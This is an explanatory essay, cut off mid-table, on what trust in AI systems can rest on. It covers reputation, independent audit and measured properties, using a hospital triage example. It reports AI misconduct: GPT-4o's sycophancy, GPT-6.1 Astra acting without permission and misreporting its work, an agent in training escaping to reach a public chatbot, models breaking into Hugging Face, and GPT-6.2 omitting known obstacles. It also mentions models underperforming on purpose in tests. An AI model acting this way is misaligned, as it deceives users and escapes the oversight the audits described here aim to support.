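# Trust in AI systems: reputation, independent audit and technical properties

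## What trust in an AI system means and what it can rest on

People and organisations often act on the output of artificial intelligence (AI) systems that they cannot check. Researchers who study trust in AI ask when this is justified and what evidence should count. Philosophers study what trust is and who or what can receive it, while researchers in computer science and human-machine interaction try to measure trust and match it to how well systems perform. Trust in AI is also a matter of public policy. In 2019 the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, an advisory body, made "trustworthy AI" the aim of its ethics guidelines. Someone who cannot check a system can base their trust on the past conduct of the company that built it, an outside examiner's findings, or features of the system that somebody has proved or measured.

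Suppose a hospital must decide whether to use an AI triage assistant in its emergency department. A nurse enters an arriving patient's age, symptoms, pulse and blood pressure, and the assistant proposes how soon a doctor should see that patient. If it mistakes a heart attack for indigestion, the patient may die waiting. The hospital cannot inspect how the assistant arrives at its proposals because the developer keeps the model secret, and even access would be of limited help. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, a survey of the philosophical literature, observe that nobody can halt a deep neural network partway through a run and claim full knowledge of its state. The managers must instead judge how much weight to give the developer's years of selling software to hospitals, a certificate from a testing body, and the error rate quoted in the sales brochure.

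### Reliance and trust

People say they trust their surgeon and also that they trust their car to start. Most philosophers distinguish trust from mere reliance, and the usual starting point is Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). One of her examples is Immanuel Kant, whose neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had overslept one morning, they might have felt disappointed, but he would not have let them down. For Baier, trusting someone means depending on their good will, accepting that they could do harm and expecting that they will not. Trust and reliance often mix. A customer may rely on a shopkeeper's interest in profit to keep poisoned food off the shelves, and also trust him to want his customers unharmed.

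Katherine Hawley, a later philosopher, based her account of trust on commitment rather than on good will, as Baier had. In her example, recounted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, a shelf gives way under a vase. The owner relied on the shelf, but it would be odd to feel betrayed by it, since a shelf has no commitments to break. Many writers now treat betrayal as the mark of broken trust, although *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that Baier claimed only that those who trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down". Kelsall goes further and denies that trust is a form of reliance at all.

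On the majority view, reliance means acting on the expectation that something will perform, without attributing motives or commitments to it. Trust is reliance on someone or something that one believes has a commitment it could betray. Trustworthiness is what makes someone or something deserve trust, whether or not anyone gives it. Durán and Pozzi illustrate the gap between trust and trustworthiness with Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for more than 20 years without a medical qualification. Her patients very likely trusted her because they did not know she was unqualified.

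Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues that people can rely on software but cannot trust it. He considers three accounts of trust. On the rational account, trust is a prediction about what someone will do. The affective account requires good will, and the normative account concerns what the trusted party ought to do. All three require that the trusting person be confident, believe the other competent, and be vulnerable to the other's actions. A triage assistant can meet those conditions. However, the affective account also requires that the trusted party be moved by the thought that someone is counting on them, and software feels nothing. The normative account requires that the trusted party be able to bear responsibility and blame, which software cannot do. The assistant does satisfy the rational account, but Ryan replies that this account describes reliance, not trust. He borrows an example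 from the philosopher Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The women can predict his conduct and rely on it, yet they do not trust him. Ryan also worries that calling a system trustworthy draws responsibility away from the companies that build and use it.

Durán and Pozzi set out the main replies, with an objection to each:

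- Georg Starke and colleagues attribute a minimal agency to AI systems. They compare them to the Berlin key, a key whose owner cannot remove it without locking the door, and which therefore plays an active part in keeping the building shut. The trouble is that agency on the scale of a key hardly seems enough to carry responsibility.
- Andrea Ferrario and colleagues keep the rational account and locate the difference in monitoring. A physician who still checks the system's recommendations merely relies on it; once she stops checking, she trusts it. But people rely on plenty of things that they never check.
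- Philip Nickel holds that a physician who hands some of her discretion to a system expects it to work as it ought to, while the obligation to make it do so falls on its designers. The physician trusts the designers *through* the system, which leaves it unclear whether she trusts the system at all.
- Margit Sutrop concludes that talk of trust in AI is really talk of trust in the people and institutions behind it. Against her stands the fact that designers cannot always foresee what a learning system will do.

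In *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024) propose a compromise that treats trust in AI and trust between people as distinct notions with a shared conceptual core.

Ryan seems to have the better conceptual argument. Those who place trust in the machine itself have to weaken the meaning of either agency or trust until trust differs little from reliance. Nickel and Sutrop avoid this only by placing some or all of the trust in people. The hospital loses little by accepting Ryan's view, since the number of heart attacks the assistant misses does not depend on whether betrayal or disappointment is the fitting response. But accepting it does change what the managers need to ask. They need to know how well the assistant performs, and also whether its developer keeps its promises when doing so costs money.

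### A commitment to something in particular

"Can we rely on the assistant?" is still too vague a question to answer. Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, make it precise by taking over the idea of commitment. They call the stated commitment a contract, in a sense wider than the legal one, and hold that all human trust in AI is contractual. On their definition a model is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of maintaining that contract. A person trusts the model to that contract if she perceives it as trustworthy in this way and accepts vulnerability to its actions. Where she perceives no risk, there is no trust. (They apply the word to systems to which users attribute intentions, and allow that "reliance" may be the better word for other automation.)

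One contract for the triage assistant might be that it places at least 98 of every 100 heart-attack patients in the most urgent group. Another might be that it does so equally well for women and men. A model can satisfy either contract without satisfying the other. A contract also covers the context in which the model is used. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a medical classifier that does well on cases resembling its training data but poorly on cases with features that were rare in that data. Similarly, an assistant trained on adults may fail in a children's ward even if the contract is worded the same.

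*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) observes that contractual trust need not be appropriate trust, because people can believe a contract will hold when it will not. Jacovi and colleagues therefore add the condition that trust is *warranted* if the model's trustworthiness causes it. The test is whether a change in what the model can do would change the trust. Their example of unwarranted trust is trust based on a polished interface. Well-funded projects tend to produce both good interfaces and good models, but a nurse whose confidence comes from the interface would stay just as confident if the model got worse. Her trust is therefore unwarranted even while the model is good. The paper cites work by Marzyeh Ghassemi and others in which an interface could raise doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy.

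Trust in a system is *calibrated* when it matches how reliable the system is. Duenser and Douglas (2023) write in *Who to Trust, How and Why* that users misuse a technology when they overestimate it and leave it unused when they underestimate it. In the emergency department, a nurse who trusts the tool too much sends a grey, sweating patient back to the waiting room because the screen shows a low score. A nurse who trusts it too little repeats every assessment by hand, so the hospital gets nothing for the money it paid. More trust is therefore a poor goal in itself, because a training course that raises the staff's confidence in a bad tool will do harm.

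### The model, the developer and the institutions around them

Ryan reports that the European expert group wanted trust to extend to the technology itself, the designers and organisations behind it, and the wider system of people and procedures in which it operates. For the hospital, these are the model, the developer and the surrounding institutions, such as regulators, testing bodies and the hospital's own safety committee. Ryan illustrates the difference between the technology and the company behind it with the auction site eBay. Users rely on the website to work and on its algorithms to show related products, but they trust the company to deal with fraud.

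Duenser and Douglas describe a "duality of trust", in the technology and in its supplier, and note that someone may use a product with confidence while distrusting the firm that sells it. Such a person may be relying on what they call procedural trust, which rests on rules and formal controls that limit the risk of depending on others. Whether that trust is justified then depends on whether the institutions behind the rules deserve confidence.

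The model is the hardest of the three objects to define, because developers keep retraining it. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ferrario, 2025) proposes that a retrained system is still the same system as long as it performs the same function, is judged by the same criteria of trustworthiness, and keeps a compatible level of trustworthiness. By that criterion, if an update makes the hospital's system much worse at detecting heart attacks, the hospital has a different system, even though the name hasn't changed.

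The developer fits the definition of trust better than the model does, though this is disputed. Hawley doubted that the distinction between trust and reliance applies to groups at all, and Bennett (2023) answers her in *Trusting groups* with an account based on commitments. A company makes promises and signs agreements that its managers can knowingly break, which seems enough for the hospital's purposes.

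### Reputation, audit and technical properties

A person's ground of trust in an AI system is the kind of evidence they base their confidence on. *Reputation* is what others believe about a developer or a system because of its past conduct. In an *audit*, an outside body examines a system or organisation against stated criteria and reports its findings. An audit may include evaluations, which test what a model does or can do, but auditors also examine records and practices. A *certification* is the outside body's statement that the system or organisation meets a standard. A *technical property* is a feature of the system itself, such as a proved bound or a measured error rate, that anyone with the right access could check.

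People believe doctors for similarly varied reasons. Jacovi and colleagues compare a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses, one who graduated from a school known for rigorous examinations, and one who supports each claim with respectable studies. The history resembles reputation, the diploma resembles certification, and the cited studies are closer to a technical property because they let others inspect part of the reasoning. Computational reliabilism, which Durán and Pozzi present as the rival to opening the black box, does not divide the evidence this way and draws on both validation tests and scientific debate.

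Audit and technical properties are easy to confuse because auditors run technical tests. Suppose an auditor feeds the assistant the records of 10,000 past patients and counts the heart attacks it misses. The auditor has observed a technical property, the miss rate, but the hospital has only a report of it. The hospital's confidence depends on whether the auditor was competent and honest, and on whether the auditor tested the version that the developer delivered. Jacovi and colleagues likewise argue that experts in general can give a layperson grounds for confidence in an AI system, but that whether an expert deserves belief is a question of trust between people.

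The hospital's confidence in the same miss rate can rest on different grounds, depending on who did the checking. If the hospital runs the test on its own past patients, its confidence rests on a technical property. If it reads the auditor's report, its confidence rests on an audit. If it takes the miss rate from the sales brochure, it has only the developer's word, and its confidence should depend on the developer's reputation for honesty.

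### What a signal is worth

A clean record, a certificate and a measured error rate are all signals, things the hospital can see that bear on something it cannot see. *Trust in AI* (2022) treats the trustworthiness of a model as a probability: the subjective likelihood, given the available evidence about its behaviour, that it will succeed on its contract. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability on new evidence, then fixes how far a signal should move the hospital. The quantity that matters is the *likelihood ratio*:

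likelihood ratio = (chance of the signal if the tool is reliable) ÷ (chance of the signal if the tool is unreliable)

To apply it, one states the starting probability as odds and multiplies:

odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

An example with invented figures shows how much the value of a certificate depends on how often the testing body passes unreliable tools. Suppose the hospital starts from a 70% chance that the triage assistant is reliable, meaning that it keeps its stated contract, and the testing body passes 95% of reliable tools. Out of 1,000 such tools, 700 are reliable and 665 of those pass. If the body is lenient and also passes 80% of unreliable tools, 240 of the other 300 pass. The chance that a certified tool is reliable is then 665 in 905, or about 73%, some three percentage points above the hospital's starting estimate. If the body is strict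 and passes only 20% of unreliable tools, 60 of the 300 pass, and the chance is 665 in 725, or about 92%.

| | Lenient certificate | Strict certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable tools that pass | 95% | 95% |
| Unreliable tools that pass | 80% | 20% |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 1.19 | 4.75 |
| Chance of reliability after a pass (70% before) | 73% | 92% |
| Chance of reliability after a fail (70% before) | 37% | 13% |

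Both bodies pass good tools at the same rate, so a body's assurance that good products seldom fail its test does not help the hospital tell a lenient body from a strict one. The managers need to know how often bad products pass, which the certificate does not show. To find out, someone has to submit tools with known faults, or track certified tools in use and count the failures. Even the lenient body fails 20% of unreliable tools but only 5% of reliable ones, so a failure should worry the hospital a good deal, though a pass should hardly reassure it.

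The ratio also bears on whether trust is warranted. If a bad tool is as likely to get a certificate as a good one, the ratio is 1 and the certificate should not change the hospital's confidence. Trust based on such a certificate is as unwarranted as the nurse's confidence in a polished screen. In the ideal evaluation scheme described by Jacovi and colleagues, a model can pass only if it is capable of keeping the contract, so the ratio's denominator is zero and a pass settles the matter. Real examinations fall between these extremes, and the hospital's initial confidence still matters. If it had started at 30% instead of 70%, a pass from the strict body would have raised it only to about 67%.

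The same arithmetic applies to the other grounds. For the developer's record, the hospital has to estimate how often a company with an unreliable triage tool would have an equally clean history. This could be very often if the company has few customers and no duty to report failures. For a measured error rate, the hospital has to estimate how often a tool that will fail on its own patients would have scored as well on the test data. To combine several signals, the hospital can multiply their ratios only if the signals are independent of one another both among reliable tools and among unreliable ones.

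## The case for reputation

A hospital has little reason to suppose that the people who built its triage assistant care about its patients, but the political theorist Russell Hardin argued that trust does not require them to. In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), he described trust as *encapsulated interest*, meaning that one party trusts another to do something when it believes the other has its own reasons to take the first party's interests seriously, usually because the other wants the relationship to continue.

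Hardin opens with a story from Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*. For years, a lieutenant colonel lends army funds to a merchant named Trifonov after each inspection of the accounts, and Trifonov always returns them in time, with interest and a present. When the army replaces the colonel, he asks for the last loan back, but Trifonov denies ever having received any money. Trifonov's character had probably not changed, but he could no longer expect more loans.

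On this view, the developer looks after the hospital's patients because it wants the hospital to renew its contract. Ryan would call this reliance rather than trust, but Hardin's account is still useful to the hospital because outsiders can judge a company's incentives more easily than its character.

### Why a firm keeps up quality that buyers cannot see

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, work out when such incentives are strong enough to make firms keep their promises. They assume that no court will enforce a promise of quality and that managers do not value honesty for its own sake. In their model, buyers cannot tell a good product from a bad one before purchase, but afterwards they freely tell each other everything, so a firm that cheats one customer loses them all.

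The threat of losing future sales does not keep firms honest in a perfectly competitive market. The price of a good product there only just covers the cost of making it, so an honest firm earns no profit on future sales and loses nothing by forfeiting them. A firm that sells shoddy goods at the full price makes a profit once and then leaves. Buyers foresee this and refuse to pay for quality.

Klein and Leffler's remedy is a price above cost, which gives the firm a stream of profit that it would lose by cheating. They find the idea in Adam Smith, who noted that goldsmiths earned more than other workers of equal skill because customers trusted them with precious metals. Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, adds that this premium repays sellers for what they invested in building a good name.

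Investments that a firm cannot recover elsewhere strengthen the incentive. By that reasoning, a developer's data centre should reassure the hospital less than the years its sales force has spent persuading doctors to use the brand, because a disgraced developer could still rent out the data centre.

A simplified version of the argument gives a condition that one can calculate. Suppose the developer earns a profit π in every period in which it has a good name. It can cut a corner now for a one-time gain G. With probability q its customers find out, and it then loses the profit π in every later period. The weight δ, a number between 0 and 1, is what a dollar of next period's profit is worth to the firm today. A dollar two periods away is worth δ², and so on, which makes the future value of the good name

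δπ + δ²π + δ³π + … = δ·π/(1−δ)

If the developer keeps its quality up, it receives all of this. If it cuts the corner, it receives G and keeps the future profits only with probability 1−q. The current period's π is the same either way and cancels out. Keeping quality up therefore pays at least as well as long as

G ≤ q·δ·π/(1−δ)

Suppose a good reputation earns the maker of the triage assistant 10 million dollars a year, and the maker could save 15 million by skipping a trial on elderly patients, whose heart attacks often come without chest pain. With δ = 0.9, the future profits from its reputation are worth 90 million. If the chance of discovery is one half, the expected loss from skipping the trial is 45 million, so the maker runs it. With δ = 0.7, those future profits are worth about 23.3 million. If the chance of discovery is also lower, at one in five, the expected loss is about 4.7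 million, so the maker skips the trial.

| Largest gain deterred when π = 10 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| q = 0.5 | 45 | 11.7 |
| q = 0.2 | 18 | 4.7 |

In Klein and Leffler's model, buyers always discover cheating, so the probability of discovery, q, is 1. At an interest rate of 5%, a good reputation is then worth 20 periods' profit. At the competitive price, the profit per period, π, is zero, so the threat of discovery doesn't deter cheating, however likely discovery is.

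In practice, q falls when developers disclose faults late, and δ falls when they replace models so fast that a good reputation soon loses its value. The condition also assumes that every customer leaves after a scandal, but a hospital that has built its procedures around the assistant may stay. If only a third of the profit is at risk, the 45 million falls to 15 million.

Reputation is an imperfect mechanism even in theory. *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* (Shapiro, 1982) shows that it can reward good quality only after a delay. When sellers set their quality once and for all, buyers get lower quality than they would if they were fully informed.

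The argument looks strongest for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion in November 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Investors at that price are paying largely for profits they expect in later years, and a developer would put many of those profits at risk if it lost the confidence of its business customers. But G may be very large too, since a company that releases a model before its rivals can win customers who might otherwise have gone to them.

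### What customers can enforce without a rule

Reputation can punish faults that nobody thought to test for, because a customer can leave without defining what is wrong, whereas a regulator has to define a fault before forbidding it. Klein and Leffler give the taste of a hamburger as an example of a quality that a court could hardly measure. Similarly, if nurses find that the triage assistant's explanations make them too ready to agree with it, the hospital can decline to renew the contract, even though no regulation mentions this fault.

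Reputation also draws on far more experience than any examiner could gather. A single hospital that sees two odd recommendations a month from an AI assistant may put them down to chance. If 200 hospitals using the same assistant pool their reports, they have about 400 cases a month and may notice that most of the patients were diabetic. Reputation can work even when buyers are poor judges of quality. *Reputation and Product Quality* (Rogerson, 1983) analyses markets in which people can judge a product only imperfectly even after using it. Better firms still end up with more customers, because fewer of their customers leave dissatisfied and word of mouth brings in more new ones.

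Reputation works where no regulator has yet acted. In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, Rosenstock (2023) observes that rules for AI tend to be either outdated immediately or too general to guarantee anything. Enforcing a contract in court also costs money, and Klein and Leffler suggest that the threat of lost business may be the cheapest way to make sellers keep their promises.

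The mechanism still depends on conditions that the hospital should check. One is that buyers know whose product failed. If the triage assistant runs on a model that its maker licenses from another company, the hospital may not know which company to blame. Klein and Leffler point out that when buyers cannot tell firms apart, bad quality reduces sales across the whole industry, so each firm has less reason to avoid it.

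Reputation also depends on customers eventually being able to see the failure, even if they could not see it before purchase. An assistant that writes rude messages will soon get a bad reputation. But if a hospital sends a woman home because of an assistant's score and she then dies of a heart attack in another town, the hospital may never connect her death with the score.

A developer's good reputation for one product may not carry over to another. Rasmusen (2012), in *Leveraging of Reputation through Umbrella Branding*, extends Klein and Leffler's model to firms with several products and finds that a firm can carry its reputation across them only if it has a monopoly on at least one. The developer might have sold the hospital excellent scheduling software for ten years, but if that software has many competitors, its good record is weaker evidence about the triage assistant than the hospital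 might assume.

### Withdrawn and delayed models

Defenders of reputation can point to occasions when a developer decided against a release or withdrew one. Such acts are stronger evidence of good intent than promises. Rosenstock argues that public statements of ethical commitment cannot by themselves show good intent, and lists several things to consider, including how much a company gives up to send a signal and how easily it can fake one. A company that withdraws a release gives something up, but it may have several reasons for doing so.

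On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted conversations in which the model flattered them, praising bad business ideas and applauding a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. Its later account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and released the update anyway.

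This is good evidence that users find faults that a developer's tests miss, and that a company responds when users complain. It is weak evidence that OpenAI was careful, since the company had overridden its own testers' doubts. OpenAI also gave up little by the withdrawal, because it had a working earlier version to go back to and could not hide a fault that was already public.

Liability could also explain the decision. A chatbot that encourages people to stop taking medication exposes its maker to lawsuits, and in October 2024 the mother of a Florida teenager had sued Character.AI, another chatbot company, over her son's suicide. Two US senators had also put some political pressure on makers of companion chatbots earlier that April by questioning them about their safety measures. Security had little to do with the decision.

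OpenAI could undo the GPT-4o update within days, but a company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, cannot withdraw them. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025) reports that in July 2025 OpenAI postponed its open-weight model for a second time, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company needed more time for safety tests. Concern for its reputation would give OpenAI a reason to test such a model longer, but so would fear of lawsuits over copies it no longer controlled.

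On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In tests the model sometimes continued a project without asking for permission, and it misreported what it had and had not done, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

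This case gives defenders of reputation a stronger argument than GPT-4o does, because OpenAI acted before any customer had encountered the fault. It also cancelled the launch a day before its developer conference, while competing with Anthropic. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model for safety reasons.

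However, OpenAI had other reasons to hold the model back:

- *Security.* In July OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. On 20 September an agent in training, meant to work offline, found a way to reach a public chatbot. Mint notes that this agent was not GPT-6.1 Astra, but OpenAI responded by pausing training and tool use for its most capable models. It would have been awkward to sell customers a new agent that exceeded its instructions a few days later.
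- *Political pressure.* The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, carries a report on the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July after the Hugging Face break-in. It would require AI companies to be able to shut down, throttle or suspend their models. The US Federal Trade Commission confirmed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies two days after OpenAI shelved the model, as The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws as FTC opens probe* reports. The investigation can explain the decision only if OpenAI already knew of it.
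- *Liability.* An agent that goes beyond its authority inside a customer's systems and then misreports what it did could do damage for which the customer would sue.

OpenAI also gave up less than it first appeared. The Taiwanese news site UDN reports in *OpenAI突取消GPT-6.1 Astra發布* that OpenAI kept the same base model for further training, so its investment was not wasted. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, two to seven weeks after 6.1 would have come out.

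That successor had a related fault. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that its two new models "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale. OpenAI's safety report on the new models, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), has a section headed "Blocker Deception". To its credit, OpenAI disclosed the fault, and it may well have judged it milder than the one in 6.1. Still, it released models that were worse than GPT-6 Astra in one of the two respects for which it had held 6.1 back.

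A example with invented figures shows how much the other motives matter. Suppose the hospital thinks a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless, and that a careful developer would shelve such a model 80% of the time. If a careless developer would shelve it 20% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 4, and the hospital's confidence that the developer is careful should rise from 50% to 80%. If investigations and recent break-ins would push even a careless developer to shelve it 60% of the time, the ratio is about 1.3, and confidence should rise only to about 57%.

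A defender of reputation can reply that Hardin's account never required a pure motive. A developer that withholds a dangerous model because it fears lawsuits protects the hospital's patients just as well as one that fears losing customers. This is fair while the fear lasts, but it weakens the claim that reputation works without a regulator. If much of the pressure came from Congress and the Federal Trade Commission, the hospital cannot count on developers to act the same way once those bodies lose interest.

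Similar commercial incentives do not always lead to similar conduct. In August 2026 OpenAI paused parts of its work on GPT-6 Astra, which Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes as perhaps the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cybersecurity. Anthropic insisted that its own safeguards were solid enough to continue. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, so each had a valuable reputation to protect. A customer who knew only how much each company stood to lose could not have told whether Anthropic had better safeguards, had a less dangerous model, or was less cautious.

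## The case for independent audit

A hospital that loses confidence in its triage assistant can buy a different one, but its patients cannot. A woman with chest pain may not even know that software placed her behind a man with a sprained wrist. Knowles and Richards (2021) argue in *The Sanction of Authority* that most people are subject to AI rather than users of it, so their distrust costs developers no sales and gives developers no reason to improve. The market pressure that Klein and Leffler describe protects the patient only if the hospital applies it on her behalf.

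### Trust in rules and sanctions

Knowles and Richards show where a common model of how people come to trust a technology fails for the public. In this model, a person forms a belief about how able and well-meaning the other party is, decides whether to accept the risk, and then acts. A patient scored by an AI assistant lacks the expertise to form that belief, doesn't know what risk the assistant poses, and cannot refuse to be scored. Even an expert patient would have to repeat the assessment for her bank, her insurer and every other organisation that uses AI on her.

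People face a similar difficulty with doctors, whose competence few patients can judge. Drawing on the sociologist Anthony Giddens, Knowles and Richards argue that people in complex societies trust the institutions that keep experts in line, rather than assessing each expert themselves. Such institutions need a shared language for recognising good practice, norms backed by visible sanctions, and someone with the power to enforce them. For AI, developers would have to document agreed facts about their systems, and expert auditors would use those documents to weed out harmful systems. Knowles and Richards also want a body of decisions on particular systems, like case law, so that auditors judge similar systems alike. They oppose explaining the inner workings of models to the public, because doing so suggests that people should judge the models themselves.

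This argument comes from sociological theory, and it is better at explaining why people might trust AI than at showing whether they should. A lenient regulator can issue certificates and announce sanctions as readily as a strict one. Jacovi and colleagues would call the patient's confidence warranted only if it would fall when the assistant got worse. Whether it would fall depends on what the auditors behind the certificate can find out.

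### Why outside examiners need inside information

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) addresses that question for frontier developers, which it defines as companies whose models are no more than a year behind the best. Its 48 authors do not all endorse every claim in it. Several work for organisations that evaluate or certify AI systems and would benefit from the industry the paper proposes.

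Brundage and colleagues want independent experts to examine confidential material from AI developers and publish their conclusions, as financial auditors do with company accounts. They argue that neither developers nor outsiders can currently give buyers what they need. Developers know their systems but have a motive to report good results, while outside testers have less of a motive to do so but usually see only what any customer sees. Publishing everything would not solve the problem, because developers have good reasons to keep some details secret, such as how a model might help someone make a biological weapon, and most readers could not interpret the rest.

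Supporters of independent audit also argue for it on commercial grounds. A careless developer can make the same safety claims as a careful one for less money, and a credible audit would let the careful developer prove its claims. Thousands of hospitals could also use the same audit report instead of each hiring its own experts.

Brundage and colleagues cite government institutes in Britain and the United States as evidence that outsiders find real faults. The institutes tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. Evidence from other industries is mixed. Brundage and colleagues blame the Boeing 737 MAX crashes partly on regulators who let the manufacturer certify its own work. But they also cite Enron and Wirecard, which collapsed in fraud despite having auditors, as a warning about auditors who depend on a few large clients for their fees.

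### The steps of an audit

Suppose the triage assistant runs on a model from a frontier developer. The developer claims that the model will not help anyone plan a cyberattack and that no model goes on sale without the safety team's approval.

The auditor and the developer first agree on which systems and risks the audit will cover. Brundage and colleagues recommend covering four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of or tampering with models and data, and harms that arise as people interact with AI, such as emotional dependence. The auditor should be free to widen the scope if something worrying turns up.

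The auditor also needs criteria to judge against, which can come from the law, industry standards or the developer's own policies. A developer that promised very little will pass easily if it is judged only on its own promises, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to apply the industry's best practice as well. They concede that there are no agreed detailed criteria for frontier AI yet.

Next, the developer gives the auditor access to its models, records and staff. To protect trade secrets, the developer may insist that the auditor work on its premises or on monitored laptops. The auditor also needs to protect its test questions, because a developer that sees them can train its model to answer them. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to look at the questions or keep them. Auditors can also plant distinctive strings of text among the questions and check later models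 for traces of them.

To test the claim about cyberattacks, the auditor asks the model for help with attacks and tries to get around its safeguards. For the claim about approvals, she picks a past release and looks for the safety team's decision, its date and the test results the team had seen. Ideally she writes down her questions and pass marks beforehand, so she cannot adjust them to fit the results. She must also confirm that the version she tested is the one customers use.

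The auditor then drafts her findings. The developer may correct factual errors, and the record should include any objections it raises. If the developer refused access without good reason, she should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do. Her report gives the scope of the audit, her conclusions and reasoning, how confident a reader can be in those conclusions, and her recommendations. Developers can often fix faults before publication, which is good for safety but makes a favourable report harder to interpret. A reader may not learn whether the auditor found nothing wrong or found ten serious faults that the developer then fixed.

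The developer's board and senior managers should receive the full report, and in some cases regulators should too. The hospital would probably see only a public summary, with the auditor's statement that it is fair.

The consequences of an audit depend on other people. A regulator might fine the developer, an insurer might charge it a higher premium, or a government department might buy from someone else. An audit's conclusions also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want them to expire automatically when the developer makes a material change, but experts have not agreed on how large a change must be to count as material.

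### What each kind of access reveals

An auditor with *black-box* access can send inputs to a model and read its outputs. *White-box* access adds the weights, the architecture and the training data. *Grey-box* access lies in between. Company records and interviews show how people made decisions, which access to the model cannot reveal.

| Access | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
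| Black-box | Harmful abilities that standard tests bring out | Abilities that need more skilful prompting |
| Grey-box | Signs that a model underperforms on purpose in tests | Problems in systems the auditor did not sample |
| White-box | Evidence from inside the model about how it produces its outputs | Weaknesses in the company's decisions and security |
| Records and interviews | Whether staff follow the stated rules | Documents that the company withheld or falsified |

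Auditors can learn more from black-box access if the developer provides several versions of the model. The version on sale may refuse every request for help with a cyberattack, which shows that its safeguards worked against those requests. A version without safeguards shows what an attacker could get from the model if the safeguards failed. Auditors who have permission to train the model further can also check how easily someone could remove the refusals.

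Training a large model takes a great deal of computing power, so an auditor who can use records to account for all of a developer's computers may notice a model that nobody mentioned. Such accounting is hard to do well, and in less thorough audits the auditor will have to take the developer's word for how it used its computers.

In December 2025, according to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators still had the same access as ordinary users, though government institutes had begun to see more, including some internal documents. Developers may be more willing to grant access if software lets an evaluator test a model while each side keeps its material hidden from the other. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried such software, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

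### Why the company and not only the model

An auditor can reach a correct conclusion about one model and still mislead people about the company's risks. Brundage and colleagues call this an *abstraction error* and describe four ways to make it:

- *Portfolio blindness.* Developers run many models at once, including research versions and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. The auditor may examine only the best-behaved one.
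- *Configuration drift.* The developer keeps the same model but loosens a filter or connects a new tool, so the product no longer behaves as it did in the audit.
- *Unsafe combinations of safe parts.* A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help to carry it out when other software splits the task into many small steps.
- *Boundary mismatch.* A company may protect its public service well but its stored weights badly. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the safeguards that the auditor tested. At least two frontier developers have already had research stolen.

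To avoid these errors, Brundage and colleagues want the lead auditor to examine a company's models and systems, its computing hardware and its governance together. OpenAI's troubles in September 2026 support this approach. The agent that reached a public chatbot on 20 September was still in training, so an auditor who examined only the products on sale would not have tested it.

A drawback of the wider approach is that it relies more on the auditor's judgment. An auditor can count missed heart attacks, but she has to form an opinion about a company's safety culture, and another auditor might form a different one. Brundage and colleagues themselves recommend measuring how often auditors agree when they see the same evidence.

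The hospital would also learn little from a good report on a frontier developer about whether the triage assistant works for elderly patients. Brundage and colleagues accept that high-risk uses need their own assessments, but argue that an audit of a company that builds on a frontier model is fully credible only if someone has audited that model too.

### Four levels of assurance

Audits differ greatly in depth, so a buyer who reads only that a company "passed" cannot tell how thorough its audit was. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

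| Level | Duration | Typical access | Deception it should withstand | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to versions of one system, a few internal documents | None | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems, safety documents, interviews across several teams | Selective reporting of favourable results | $1 million or more |
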